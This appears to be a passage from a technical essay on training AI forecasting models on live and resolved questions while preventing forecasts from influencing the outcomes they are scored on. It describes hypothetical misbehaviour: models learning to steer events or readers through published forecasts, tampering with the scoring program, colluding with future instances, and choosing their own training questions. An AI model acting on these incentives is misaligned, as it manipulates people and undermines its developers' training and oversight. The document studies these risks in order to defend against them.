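A model can sometimes infer a question's answer from the fact that the question has already resolved, even if no document leaks the answer. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a question written in 2021 that asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, an age she would have reached in 2026. A model that has information that it is being graded in 2025 can infer that the answer must be No, because a Yes could not have been settled yet. The researchers found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset and at least 10% in another had resolved early in this way.

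Questions generated from news have a related problem, since newspapers mostly report things that happened. One dataset includes a question about whether someone will find a body in a trash can on a specific block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this in advance, so the detail suggests the answer is Yes.

To measure how much such clues reveal, Paleka and colleagues trained a small 2021 language model on the question text alone, with no news. On four-choice questions from that dataset, it was right up to 80% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. It was right only 55% of the time on yes/no questions from Metaculus and 59% on those from Manifold, another forecasting site, where guessing would give 50%. Developers of any pipeline can run this test before training, and it takes little compute. If a weak model does well without evidence, the forecaster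 can earn rewards from the same clues.

Developers can deal with much of this by taking two precautions. They can keep only questions whose scheduled deadline has passed, so that either answer was possible when they built the dataset, as Turtel and colleagues did for their 2025 test set. They can also write each question using only material from before the forecast date, as the pipeline in *Future-as-Label* does. But that pipeline discards questions it can't resolve with confidence, so its dataset may still favour events that received clear coverage.

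Training itself can give a model hindsight. If the model learns who won an election, it can infer the answer to a later training question about the winner's party primary. Turtel and colleagues' 2025 runs used each question once, in date order, because repeating questions made the models overfit severely. Paleka and colleagues warn that in date order, the model has already learned from everything just before each new event, so it only practises short-range forecasting. Chandak and colleagues saw no notable difference between date order and random order. Order may therefore matter less than repetition, but the comparison of date order and random order comes from one pipeline.

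### A supply that shrinks with each new model

Backtesting can only use events between the model's knowledge cutoff and the present. Paleka and colleagues point out that this window is narrowing, because developers release models sooner after their cutoffs and replace them faster. A narrow window also excludes long-range questions, which can't open and resolve within it. If developers start updating models' knowledge continuously, backtesting them may become impossible.

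Forecast-Dojo shows that a market may supply few good training questions. Ye and colleagues began with 13,671 Polymarket events from June 2025 to February 2026. Requiring each event to last at least eight days left 9,051, and requiring steady trading left 1,965. They then removed events that were nearly certain or whose prices hardly moved, followed by those with too little evidence or leaked information, which left 1,338 for training.

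Suppose these events closed at an even rate over the nine months. A base model with a cutoff of 1 December 2025, the date reported for GPT-5.5, could use about 440 of them. With GPT-5.6 Sol's cutoff of 16 February 2026, only about 60 would remain. A dataset that suits one base model may therefore be almost useless for one with a later cutoff.

Developers can get more training questions from the same resolved events by asking about each event on several dates. *AlphaBet* turned 1,028 events into 3,965 forecasting tasks, each with the news available on its date. Training on all of them improved the Brier score to 0.626, from 0.668 when each event appeared on only one date. The improvement was largest for forecasts made more than two weeks before the market closed. The extra tasks give the model more situations to learn from, but all forecasts for an event share one outcome, so they don't average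 out luck as well as separate events would.

Generating questions from news yields far more of them. Chandak and colleagues kept 7% of their candidates and still had more than 52,000 questions. The drawbacks are the clues described above and any bias from the choice of newspapers.

A developer can also keep using an older base model. Gpt-oss-120b has a cutoff of June 2024, which gave Mantic well over a year of events to train on. The model started below all the frontier models in Mantic's comparison, so some of the training went into catching up. Using an older model also means training on older events. The trained forecasters in *AlphaBet* and OpenForecaster improved on questions from later periods, but those periods began almost as soon as the training data ended and lasted only three or four months. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well lessons from 2024 apply to the events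 of 2026.

### What backtesting leaves open

Backtesting meets Bengio and colleagues' standard for consequence-invariant training only if developers also choose checkpoints using fixed data. Ye and colleagues chose *AlphaBet*'s checkpoint using separate resolved events, while *Future-as-Label* used a fixed training procedure and did not select among checkpoints.

The developer's next dataset may include events that an earlier model had publicly forecast. If the dataset leaves out those forecasts, the new model will treat outcomes they helped cause as if they had happened independently of the forecasts. A dated log of every published forecast lets the developer include those forecasts in the evidence or drop the affected questions.

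Backtesting also does not settle how the model will behave after release. If the model's original training data gave it a tendency to steer readers, backtesting does not penalize that tendency.

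## Keeping live forecasts unpublished, for good or until the question resolves

Live training avoids two problems with backtesting, leaked answers and a dwindling supply of events, but it gives people time to act on a forecast before the outcome is known. The simplest way to prevent this is to keep the forecast from them. A developer can seal it, so that only the automatic scoring system ever has access to it, or embargo it, publishing it only after the question resolves.

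Keeping a forecast unpublished, whether for good or until the question resolves, doesn't slow training, because the forecast can't be scored until the outcome is known anyway. But people who could have used the forecast don't see it before the question resolves.

### What may read a sealed forecast

*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, a post about AI systems that only answer questions, gives the basic argument for keeping predictions sealed. If only a program that compares a prediction with the correct answer has access to it during training, the prediction can't make itself come true. People may read the question, but the prediction has to stay in isolated storage until the comparison so that it can't affect how anyone determines the answer.

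In a forecasting pipeline, the scoring system also has to include the software that updates the model, and that software needs the whole rollout, not just the probability. The seal should cover the whole rollout too. In Han and colleagues' FutureWorld, the stored record contains every search, the results and the final probability, and someone who read only the searches could often guess the rest.

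Forecasts are most likely to leak through ordinary engineering tools. Training software often prints sample rollouts so that engineers can spot malfunctions, and error reports can include the text of a failed rollout. A dashboard that plots the average forecast reveals a lot when most of the day's questions concern one election. More staff may have access to backups than to the original files, and a company that rents out the servers may keep its own logs. Search queries leave the pipeline while the rollout is still running (FutureWorld sends them through an outside search service), so sealing the stored file doesn't protect them.

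Most of these leaks are easy to fix. Engineers can debug on resolved questions, and dashboards can leave out forecasts until their questions resolve. Dashboards can safely show reward curves, since no reward exists until a question resolves. The developer can also encrypt the rollouts, give the key only to the scoring system, and log every use of it.

Live forecasts should be hidden from the model's developers too. To keep human judgement out of its 2024 bot tournament, Metaculus barred bot makers from previewing their bots' forecasts on open questions and then changing the bots in response, though it let them test on closed questions. In training, the same rule would stop an engineer from acting on a forecast or adjusting the model because of it.

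Sealing also depends on a secure scoring system. In a comment on *Counterfactual Oracles*, Alex Turner objects that a capable model might tamper with the program computing the score, since that program is a physical system. The post's author thinks the risk is much smaller with a sealed prediction and a simple scoring rule, but accepts part of the point. As long as tampering is impossible, a model that tries to be accurate behaves the same as one that tries to lower the computed penalty, so training can't favor one over the other.

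### Why one published rollout is too many

Suppose FutureWorld's developers sealed three of the four rollouts on a question, published the fourth and trained only on the sealed ones. Training could still reward the model for influencing the outcome. All four rollouts come from the same model and tend to give similar answers, and the published one can change the outcome that the other three are scored on.

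In the earlier example with a = 0.1 and b = 0.8, publishing 1 has an expected penalty of 0.10, compared with 0.25 for publishing 0.5. Sealed rollouts that give the same answer as the published forecast get the same penalty. Suppose a developer used only sealed scores to compare a checkpoint that always answers 1 with one that always answers 0.5. The developer would keep the first, although its whole advantage would come from the effect of its published forecasts, which were never scored.

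The GRPO update is less of a problem here, because it credits each sealed rollout for its own answer, which had no effect on the event. However, a model that reasoned about its training could infer that its other rollouts will probably give the same answer, and pick the one that earns the most reward across all of them. Both points are theoretical, and no experiment has tested them on a forecasting model.

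It is therefore safer to seal everything the model predicts about an event, including averages, forecasts from later checkpoints and answers to related questions. If a developer seals the forecast for an interest rate cut by March but publishes 20% for a cut by June, readers can infer that the March forecast is at most 20%, assuming the model is consistent. Sealing a forecast also achieves little if the public can ask the same checkpoint the same question. And the developer can't seal other forecasters' published answers, which may influence the event too.

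### When an embargo can end

An embargo should last until the question resolves, which could mean either when the outcome becomes fixed or when someone officially records it. Two questions in Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* show the difference. One was about how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026. After 31 March, no forecast could change the number of deliveries, although the company had yet to report it. The other was about where March 2026 would stand in the temperature rankings of NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency. No forecast could change the month's temperatures either, but the question was about the ranking NOAA would report, so the answer still depended on people at the agency.

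A forecast is very unlikely to sway NOAA's figures. An official deciding whether a ceasefire "held" has more discretion, and a published forecast could influence that decision after the fighting has stopped. The safe rule is to publish only after the training system has stored the recorded answer and the developer has ruled out changing the reward later.

The gap between the two moments can be long. Metaculus (2026) expected most of its spring questions to resolve by 8 May but allowed until 31 May for slow sources. FutureWorld's separate benchmark waits two days for answers, rather than the one day used in training, so that more are available. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), a collection of political forecasts, labels questions by the date Metaculus recorded the result, which can be later than the event itself. An auditor needs both dates and the date of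 publication.

Forecasting tournaments also hide forecasts, but usually for a shorter time. In spring 2026, Metaculus opened each bot question for an hour and a half. It hid the bots' forecasts from the professionals answering the same question, and hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots to prevent copying. Hiding forecasts until a question closes is enough to prevent copying, but a forecast published after that can still influence the outcome until the question resolves. In the 2024 tournament, Metaculus kept each bot's written reasoning private for the 24 hours that a question was open, then made it public. That tournament began on 8 July, and Metaculus' *Comparing Forecasting Track Records for AI Benchmarking* (2024) states that its questions would resolve by early October. Reasoning about the first questions could therefore have been public for almost three months before the outcome.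 A developer who trained on such a tournament's results would lack the protection of keeping forecasts hidden until questions resolve.

A forecast embargoed until its question resolves can still influence later events. Once a central bank has announced its January decision, publishing the model's January forecast can't affect that decision. But traders who read the forecast may learn how the model interprets the bank and apply this to the March meeting. Training doesn't reward the January rollout for this effect, because its reward is already settled. The March outcome may still differ from what it would have been if the developer had never published the January forecast.

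### Proving that the forecast came first

Readers of an embargoed forecast have to trust that the developer didn't write it after the event. A cryptographic commitment removes most of the need for trust, and works as follows:

1. The developer puts the question, the forecast and a long random number in a file.
2. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns the file into a short fingerprint.
3. The developer publishes the fingerprint immediately, through a timestamping service that it doesn't control.
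4. After the question resolves, the developer publishes the file, and anyone can recompute the fingerprint and compare.

The fingerprint doesn't reveal the forecast. Without the random number, though, a reader who knew the file's format could compute the fingerprints for all 101 whole percentages from 0 to 100 and see which one matched. The developer can't swap in a better forecast later, because nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same SHA-256 fingerprint.

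FutureWorld makes 2,000 rollouts a day, and a developer could commit to all of them with one fingerprint by using a Merkle tree. This method hashes the files in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one fingerprint remains. To prove later that a particular rollout was in the batch, the developer needs to supply only 11 other fingerprints.

A developer could still commit to both 10% and 90% and later reveal whichever did better. To prevent this, the developer should commit each day to a numbered list with one official forecast per question, and eventually reveal the whole list. A commitment also can't prove that nobody read the forecast early, so the access logs are still necessary.

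### How long everyone waits

The table follows three kinds of question from day 0, when the forecast is made. It assumes the source records the outcome two days after it becomes fixed, the reward is given the same day, and the developer waits another week for corrections before publishing. The last column assumes 500 questions of that kind each day with four rollouts each, as in FutureWorld, all resolving on time. The delays are invented for illustration.

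| Question length | Outcome fixed | Reward | Embargoed forecast published | Rollouts under embargo at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One day | Day 1 | Day 3 | Day 10 | 20,000 |
| One month | Day 30 | Day 32 | Day 39 | 78,000 |
| One year | Day 365 | Day 367 | Day 374 | 748,000 |

The developer rewards sealed forecasts on the same days but never publishes them. It can delete them after the update so that it has fewer to guard, but an auditor then has less to inspect.

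For one-day questions, most of the wait for the reward comes from recording and checking the answer. For one-year questions, a pipeline that runs daily will update the model hundreds of times before the reward arrives. GRPO works best on rollouts from a recent version of the model, so updates based on year-old rollouts may be unreliable. The developer could instead save the evidence from day 0 and have the current model answer again after the outcome is known, but the model might have learned the answer from a year of training on other events.

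A sealed forecast helps users only indirectly, by improving the model. An embargoed forecast adds to a track record, which can help people decide whether to trust the model in future, but it comes too late for the decision it was about. A depositor, for example, would learn the forecast for a bank run after the bank had failed or survived. Users lose more from withheld forecasts as the models improve. In the summer 2026 Metaculus comparison, Wilson found that only four of the ten professionals ranked above every bot.

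An embargoed track record can also mislead while it is still growing because, as in backtesting, some questions resolve before their deadlines. Most of these resolve Yes, so the early record will make a model that leans towards Yes look better than it is. Readers should judge the model only on questions whose deadlines have passed.

### Earlier rewards through recursive forecasting

Arun's *Recursive forecasting* (2026) proposes shortening the wait for rewards by scoring each forecast against the model's own next forecast. The proposal is meant for models that make a real effort only on answers that will be scored soon. If such a model has always received accuracy rewards within a month, it may answer a three-month question with reasoning that looks impressive but isn't accurate.

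In Arun's example, the question is who will win an election on 7 November. The model forecasts the winner on 7 October. On 7 September, it predicts that October forecast, and on 7 August, it predicts its September answer. The September answer determines the reward for August, the October forecast determines the reward for September, and the election result determines the reward for October. For the one-year question in the table, monthly steps would bring the first reward forward from day 367 to about day 30.

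The method closely resembles temporal difference learning, a standard family of reinforcement learning algorithms that move each estimate part of the way towards the next one. With a step size of 0.1, an August estimate of 0.60 would move to 0.61 if the September estimate were 0.70.

A short calculation shows why the incentive can be honest. If the next forecast is Q, the expected penalty for forecasting q now is

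E[(q − Q)²] = (q − E[Q])² + Var(Q).

When a forecast is scored against the next one, the best report is the average of what the next forecast might be. If the next forecast will be right on average, that average is also the event's current probability. Suppose next month's forecast will be 0.5 or 0.7 with equal chance. An honest forecast of 0.6 gets a squared-error penalty of 0.01 either way. Scored against the event, it would get 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. Scoring against the next forecast therefore gives a reward that is less noisy as well as earlier.

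All of this depends on the final comparison with the real outcome. Without it, a model that answered 0.9 every month would get perfect scores whatever happened. Errors can also build up along the chain. If the model adds two percentage points of optimism at each step, its October forecast is two points too high, September's is four and August's is six, yet August's penalty reflects only the two points by which it exceeds September's. Arun expects training to correct such biases quickly because each step produces a visible error, but reports no experiments testing this.

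Similar ideas exist for human forecasters. A commenter on *Higher-Order Forecasts* suggests forecasting events as distant as 2050 with a chain of forecasts, each predicting the next year's forecast. Tereick, in *Creating Short-term Proxies for Long-term Forecasts*, recommends using short-term proxies to get feedback sooner.

One reader of Arun's post asks why developers wouldn't just use backtesting. Backtesting is the better choice when there are enough resolved events, but these are scarcest for year-long questions, so recursive forecasting could be useful for those.

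It also creates a new way for forecasts to gain from influence, because each one is now scored against the model's next forecast. Suppose the September rollout can read the August rollout and moves its forecast 30% of the way towards August's. The gap between the two forecasts shrinks by 30%, and the August penalty falls by about half, from 0.01 to 0.0049 in the example above. Training would then reward August rollouts for persuading later ones, even if the election were unaffected. A developer using this method has to hide each forecast from the model's later rollouts as well as from people. Arun raises a related worry, that a model might collude with its future instances, but is unsure how serious it is.

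Arun also limits the method to cases where the forecast doesn't substantially affect the resolution, since a public election forecast could change how people vote. An embargo on the whole chain would solve this only if it lasted until the election result was recorded. The August forecast is rewarded in September, and publishing it then would leave two months for it to influence voters.

In another of Arun's examples, several AI companies ask a forecasting system whether their competitors will keep to cautious release schedules over the next six months. It predicts that most will speed up. Each company then decides that it doesn't want to risk being the only slow one, and the forecast comes true largely because they read it. Sealing the forecast would prevent this, but the companies then couldn't use it to coordinate, which is what they wanted it for.

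## Screening out questions that a forecast could influence

Some forecasts are safe to publish before the event because nobody who reads them can change what happens. Tomorrow's highest temperature in Dallas doesn't depend on who has seen the forecast, but what an executive says on an earnings call might. A developer who wants to publish live forecasts and also train on them can do both for questions like the one about Dallas. For questions that a forecast could influence, the developer can seal the forecasts or leave the questions out of training.

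### A working definition

Let p₀ be the event's probability if nobody reads the forecast, and p(q) its probability if people read a forecast of q. The influence of that forecast is the gap between the two. The developer has to screen a question before the model answers it, so the useful number is the largest gap that any forecast could cause:

D = the largest value of |p(q) − p₀| over all possible forecasts q.

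A single forecast may have no influence even if the outcome is easy to influence. In the earlier example with a = 0.1 and b = 0.8, suppose the event has a probability of 0.5 if nobody reads a forecast. Publishing a forecast of 0.5 doesn't change that probability, but publishing 0 or 1 moves it by 40 percentage points, so D = 0.4.

D also limits how much a model can gain from influence. The expected Brier score of a forecast q is q² + (1 − 2q)p, where p is the event's probability. Replacing p₀ with p(q) changes the score by (1 − 2q)(p(q) − p₀), which is at most D. If D is 0.01, influence can improve the expected score on a question by at most 0.01. For comparison, training improved the average score by 0.025 in the 2025 Polymarket experiments by Turtel and colleagues.

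"The event" here includes its recorded result. D depends on who reads the forecast. The same forecast may have no effect when only ten engineers read it but have one when it appears on a popular website. Developers rarely know who will pass a forecast on, so it is safer to assume that it will reach the people who decide the outcome.

Nobody can measure D for a single event, because we see the outcome either with the forecast published or without it, not both. Experiments over many questions can estimate an average effect, but screening requires a judgement about each question.

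### A weaker test for short answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a looser condition. Their AI system can only choose from a short list of answers, one of which is blank. People read its answer before the outcome, so it can influence what happens. A question is "top answer preserving" if the answer that would have scored best had people been shown the blank is also the best one to give. The answer may change the outcome's probability, as long as it doesn't change which answer is best.

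Suppose a football team has an 80% chance of winning if nobody publishes a forecast. Predicting a win raises the chance to 85%, perhaps by giving the players confidence, and predicting that they won't win lowers it to 70%. "Win" is the best answer whichever prediction is published, so the question passes the screen.

According to Armstrong and O'Rourke, the worst questions are those where the system can make an unlikely answer likely just by giving it. The example with a = 0.1 and b = 0.8 comes close to this, because whichever outcome the system announces happens nine times in ten.

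Passing this test isn't enough if the model gives probabilities. Suppose the football team's chance of winning rises in a straight line from 70% to 85% as the published forecast goes from 0 to 100%. The self-consistent forecast is about 82.4%, but the best-scoring one is 89.3%, which gives the team an 83.4% chance. The score rewards the model for overstating the chance by six points, even though "win" is the best answer whatever forecast is published.

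The same definition becomes much stricter if the list of answers contains every whole percentage from 0 to 100. The best answer is then 80% if nobody reads it and 89% if people do, so the question fails. The looser version works for training a model to pick an option, but a model that gives probabilities needs a limit on D. Both require someone to judge what would have happened without the forecast, and Armstrong and O'Rourke don't say how to do that.

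### How US regulators judge event contracts

Regulators of prediction markets have to make similar judgements. In the United States, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees the exchanges where people trade event contracts, which pay out depending on what happens. By law, an exchange may list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". According to a CFTC notice in the Federal Register (2026), exchanges can certify this themselves, as late as one business day before trading starts.

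CFTC staff have gradually explained what makes a contract risky. JD Supra's *CFTC Issues Guidance and Advanced Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* summarises advice that the risk may be higher when the outcome depends on one person or a small group, such as the officials in a sports match. In September 2026 the staff addressed "mention markets", which *CFTC Issues Staff Advisory on "Mention Market" Event Contracts* (2026) describes as contracts on whether someone will say certain words, appear at an event or interact with another person.

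The September advisory doesn't ban such contracts. It presumes that they are open to manipulation and expects the exchange to show that its safeguards are adequate, as Randall (2026), in *CFTC warns prediction market exchanges on 'mention markets'*, reports. The staff will consider four things:

- whether the person has legal, professional or fiduciary duties that would deter manipulation
- whether someone else could pressure the person into changing the outcome
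- whether outsiders can verify what the person did, under substantial public scrutiny
- whether the exchange has surveillance and trading limits designed for that contract

The advisory followed the CFTC's first settlement of a case alleging manipulation in a prediction market. The agency found that George Santos, a former member of Congress, had traded a contract on whether he would attend the 2026 State of the Union address while posting misleading statements to move its price. He had to return about $17,570 in profits and pay a $17,500 penalty.

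These considerations, except for the exchange's own surveillance, also apply to forecasting questions. However, regulators mainly worry about people who exploit their control or private knowledge for money, whereas a forecast can change an outcome without anyone behaving badly, as when depositors read a forecast of a bank run and withdraw their savings.

Randall reports that the advisory contrasts mention markets with contracts on Federal Reserve decisions, election results and aggregate sports scores, which no single person controls. That makes those outcomes harder to rig, but a forecast might still influence them. A screen that excluded only outcomes one person controls would allow a question about a bank run, even though a forecast could start a run by reaching thousands of depositors at once.

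### The Coinbase earnings call

One person can easily settle such a question. At the end of Coinbase's quarterly earnings call on 30 October 2025, Brian Armstrong, the cryptocurrency exchange's chief executive, said he had been distracted by a prediction market on what the company would say, DL News reported. He then listed words that people had bet on: "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3".

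The bets were worth about $84,000, according to Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025). Futurism reported that almost all of that money was bet on the exchange Kalshi, where the odds for "Bitcoin", "Prediction Market" and "Web 3" jumped to just under 100%.

S&P Global (2026) reports that he later said it "happened spontaneously" after a colleague posted a link in the team's chat. Chester Spatt, a former chief economist of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, told S&P Global that it could count as market manipulation even if it wasn't insider trading. Coinbase described the remarks as lighthearted. If so, amusement was enough to motivate him, and screening only for people with money at stake would have missed this case.

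The case is limited evidence that forecasts influence events, because Brian Armstrong apparently responded to the list of words. He might have read out the same list whether the market had given each word a 10% or a 90% chance. If the probabilities made no difference, training on this event wouldn't have rewarded one forecast over another for its influence. Sealing the forecasts wouldn't have prevented the stunt, because the questions were public.

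A published probability could still influence what a speaker says on such a call, since the speaker might find it funnier to say a word that a well-known model had given a 2% chance. A developer who publishes questions as well as forecasts should therefore screen the questions before publishing either.

### The checklist

The following five questions turn the definition into something that a person or a language model can apply:

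1. **Who decides the outcome?** It may be nobody, one person, a small group or a crowd. Include people who work behind the scenes, such as whoever writes the speaker's script.
2. **Would they see the forecast?** For public forecasts about named people or companies, assume that they would. If they already see many similar forecasts, such as betting odds, one more may add little.
3. **Could they act in time?** A forecast published after the polls close can't change how people vote.
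4. **How cheap is the act?** Consider money, effort, legal duties and reputation, as well as whether someone else could apply pressure.
5. **Could someone alter the resolution source?** Look for vague criteria, an official with discretion, or a web page that one person can edit.

To change the event itself, someone must be able to influence it, learn of the forecast, have time to act, and be able to act without too much effort or expense. If any of these conditions clearly isn't met, that route is ruled out, so the checklist shouldn't produce an average score. For example, voters can't act on a forecast after the polls close, even if they see it and find voting easy. Altering the resolution source is a separate route, so a serious problem there is enough to fail the question even if no one can change the event.

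It also makes sense to copy the CFTC staff's presumption by rejecting any question whose outcome one person can easily decide, unless someone records a good reason to keep it.

The table applies the checklist to examples that Han and colleagues give from FutureWorld. The Dallas question illustrates their training data, and the others come from their separate benchmark. The model isn't trained on the benchmark, but a forecast's influence on those questions could still matter if developers used the results to choose a checkpoint. The table's verdicts are judgement calls.

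| Question | Who decides | Could they respond in time? | Cost of changing the outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the highest temperature in Dallas be 84–85°F on April 18? | Nobody | No | Not possible, apart from interfering with the reading | Keep |
| Who will win the football match between Shimizu S-Pulse and V-Varen Nagasaki? | Players, coaches and the referee | Yes | High for most of them | Keep |
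| Which of 22 listed words or phrases will Google say on its next earnings call? | A few speakers and whoever writes their scripts | Yes | Almost nothing | Remove |
| Will Trump visit North Korea by April 30? | Two governments | Perhaps, depending on the date of the forecast | High to arrange, lower to cancel | Second look |
| What will a certain type of hog cost in China on April 29? | Many buyers and sellers | Yes, if traders follow the forecast | Low for each trader | Second look |

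The range in the Dallas question is narrow, so an error of one degree in the reading could change the answer. A forecast gives people little reason to interfere with a thermometer, but that would change if they could bet large sums on the reading.

The question about the football match passes the screen because the players already have strong reasons to win and the public can usually see bookmakers' odds. A question about whether the referee will award a penalty would be riskier, since the answer depends on one person's decision. Banning or allowing all sports questions would miss this difference.

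Google's executives would probably mention "YouTube" anyway, so a forecast could do little to make that more likely. It could raise the chances of "Banana" and "CAPTCHA", which are also on the list, by much more. The developer could screen each option separately, but dropping the whole question is simpler.

### Automating the screen

US exchanges certified about 1,600 event contracts in all of 2025, according to the CFTC's notice. FutureWorld produces more questions than that in a day, so people can't review each one carefully.

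Neither FutureWorld nor *Future-as-Label* describes a filter for questions that a forecast could influence. Turtel and colleagues generated questions about politics, economics and corporate actions for *Future-as-Label*, but it is a backtest, so it doesn't need such a filter. FutureWorld trains on open questions and already uses a separate language model to apply three other filters. That model could also screen for influence. The design below is a proposal, and its error rates are assumptions.

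The language-model judge should receive the question, the resolution source, the deadline and the time of publication. It should name who could change the outcome, work through the checklist and then estimate D. It should also consider the forecasting model's other published forecasts, because a heatwave forecast, for example, could change tomorrow's electricity demand even if nobody reads the demand forecast.

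FutureWorld builds its questions from fixed rules or templates, so a reviewer could classify most templates by hand before the judge sees any questions. One decision would then cover, for example, every question about a city's highest temperature. The judge would handle only the sources that produce some questions a forecast could influence and some it couldn't.

The developer also needs human-labelled questions to test the judge and set its threshold. Two people should label each question separately and discuss their disagreements. If 5% of questions are influenceable, a random sample of 1,000 will contain only about 50 of them. A judge that caught 45 of those 50 would have a measured catch rate of 90%, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points. Adding questions that are likely to be influenceable gives a better estimate of the catch rate, but the developer still needs the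 random sample to estimate how common influenceable questions are.

These labels can only show whether the judge agrees with the human labellers. If both overlook a way for forecasts to affect the outcome, the judge will still score well on the test.

### What an imperfect screen leaves behind

Suppose a developer has 10,000 questions, of which 500 (5%) are influenceable, and the screen classifies 90% of each kind correctly. It removes 450 influenceable questions and 950 harmless ones, so roughly two thirds of the removed questions are harmless. Of the 8,600 questions that remain, 50 (about 0.6%) are influenceable.

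Changing the threshold makes one kind of error less common and the other more common. The middle row of the table is the case above, and the rates in the other rows are invented for comparison.

| Influenceable questions caught | Harmless questions wrongly removed | Questions left | Influenceable questions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3% (285) | 9,365 | 150 (1.6%) |
| 90% | 10% (950) | 8,600 | 50 (0.6%) |
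| 98% | 30% (2,850) | 6,660 | 10 (0.15%) |

Moving from the first row to the second removes about seven harmless questions for each extra influenceable one caught, and moving from the second to the third removes nearly 50. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many questions the developer can spare. FutureWorld uses only 500 of its roughly 2,047 daily questions, so removing 14% would still leave about 1,760 to choose from. A developer with a dataset of a few thousand carefully written questions can spare fewer.

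The share of influenceable questions left after screening also depends on how many there were at the start. If 30% of the questions were influenceable, as might happen in a dataset mostly about politics and companies, 300 of the 6,600 questions that passed the 90% screen would be influenceable, or 4.5%. A screen tested on weather and sport may therefore leave a larger share of influenceable questions in a political dataset.

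A second judge can reduce either kind of error, depending on which questions it reviews. Suppose it is also right 90% of the time and its mistakes are independent of the first judge's. If it reviews the 1,400 removed questions and restores those it considers harmless, the developer gets back 855 harmless questions and 45 influenceable ones. The set then has 9,500 questions, 95 of them influenceable. If it instead reviews the 8,600 remaining questions and removes those it considers influenceable, the developer loses another 855 harmless questions but keeps only five influenceable ones among 7,700.

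Two copies of the same language model given the same instructions probably won't make independent mistakes, so it is better to send borderline cases to a different model with more information about how the outcome is decided, and then to a person if the two models disagree. For example, whether a forecast could influence a hog price might depend on whether the published price comes from an official survey or a handful of traders.

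Spot checks then show whether the screen is still working. In the example, a random sample of 200 of the 8,600 questions would contain about one influenceable question on average, with a 31% chance of containing none. A sample of 500 lowers that chance to about 5%. The reviewer should also sample the removed questions, since a judge that becomes too cautious could discard whole subjects unnoticed.

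The number of questions missed by screening doesn't show how much influence remains. The 50 missed questions might all be borderline cases in which a forecast could barely matter. Or the judge might have missed them because the influence was unusual, and some could be among the questions that a forecast would influence most. In the earlier example with a = 0.1 and b = 0.8, four questions were enough for the gain from influence to match the noise in the scores. Fifty missed questions of that kind could be a serious problem if the model learned to recognise them. It is therefore safer to seal forecasts on questions that narrowly pass screening than to publish them.

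### Whether the trained model can judge its own questions

A strong forecasting model might be good at identifying questions that a forecast could influence, since it has learned what affects events. Using it for this would also avoid running a second model. But its judgments would then affect which questions it is trained on.

The danger is greatest if the model decides whether to accept a question during the rollout and training rewards that decision. The developer then has to assign a reward for rejecting a question. The best possible Brier reward is 0, so if rejecting also earns 0, the model does best by rejecting everything. If rejecting earns −0.25, the model does best by accepting any question on which it expects a penalty below 0.25. That includes questions whose outcomes it can make more predictable by influencing them, which the screen should remove.

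Making the screening decision in a separate, unrewarded step removes this direct incentive. But the judge would still change with every training update, so a threshold that worked on the labelled questions might later stop working. And if the model had acquired an aim of influencing events, it would have a reason to let influenceable questions through.

A checkpoint that chooses its own questions can score better than other checkpoints by choosing easier questions, or ones that its published forecasts can influence. The developer should compare checkpoints on the same set of questions, which none of the checkpoints helped choose.

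Using a separate, frozen model as the judge avoids most of this. *Future-as-Label* similarly keeps the model that determines outcomes separate from the forecaster. A frozen copy of the forecaster's base model would also stay the same throughout training, but it might overlook the same things as the forecaster, so a model from another developer seems a better choice.

The trained model could still help by flagging questions for human review after the frozen judge has passed them. As long as the model cannot approve or remove questions itself, the developer can use its knowledge without letting it choose its own training data.

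Even if the judge is frozen, its decisions can't be checked against outcomes the way forecasts can, because an outcome doesn't reveal whether a forecast could have changed it. Turtel and colleagues make a related criticism of training on rewards from model-based judges, which assess the same information that the forecaster had and can pass on their own biases. Human spot checks are therefore important, although people can misjudge influence too.

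The developer should record each screening decision before the model makes its forecast. Otherwise, someone could drop a question after seeing an embarrassing forecast or an unexpected result, and the remaining outcomes would no longer be a fair sample.

### What the screen costs

Users often want forecasts about elections, markets and company decisions, and these are the questions a strict screen is most likely to remove. A model trained mainly on weather, sport and official statistics may learn little about how politicians bargain or how executives respond to pressure. It would also get no practice predicting how people react to forecasts.

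It is unclear how much screening out these questions would reduce accuracy. Han and colleagues found that eight days of training improved forecasts in most subject areas, and that training on yes/no questions also improved answers to multiple-choice and numerical ones. This suggests that some of what the models learned was general. But the training questions covered many subjects, so the results don't show how well a model would forecast politics if its training had left politics out.

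Developers could safely test how screening affects accuracy by using resolved events, which forecasts can no longer influence. They would train one model on questions about all subjects and another on the same number of questions that pass the screen. Both models would then answer resolved questions about politics and companies that neither had seen in training. The difference in their scores would estimate how much screening reduces accuracy on those subjects.

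Developers can also keep some of these subjects by asking about them later. After the polls close, a model can forecast an election result without affecting any votes. After a company's quarter ends, a model can forecast its unreported sales, as in the earlier Tesla example. A forecast could still influence the recorded result through the vote count or the company's accounts, so these questions need checking too. They also give the model less practice at making the long-range forecasts that people can use to make decisions.

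The model can still learn from past elections and company decisions through backtesting, or from current ones if the developer seals its forecasts.

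## Separating the model in training from the published model

Sealing every forecast protects training but leaves users without forecasts. A developer can give users forecasts and still train on live questions by keeping two copies of the model. One is a frozen checkpoint that answers the public's questions, including those about elections and markets, and is never trained on the results. The other trains on its own sealed forecasts. Every few weeks, the developer replaces the published checkpoint with a newer one from training.

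The published forecasts can still change events, including events that the other copy is training on. But that copy gains nothing by it. In the earlier example with a = 0.1 and b = 0.8, suppose the published checkpoint announces 1, which makes the event 90% likely. A sealed forecast of q on the same question then has an expected Brier score of

(q − 0.9)² + 0.09.

The 0.09 is the uncertainty left in the event. A sealed forecast can't change the event's probability, so the best answer is that probability, 0.9. The published answer of 1 scores better than an honest 0.5 would have, but no training update uses that score. The argument is weaker if the two checkpoints are so alike that they usually give the same answer.

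### What has to stay apart

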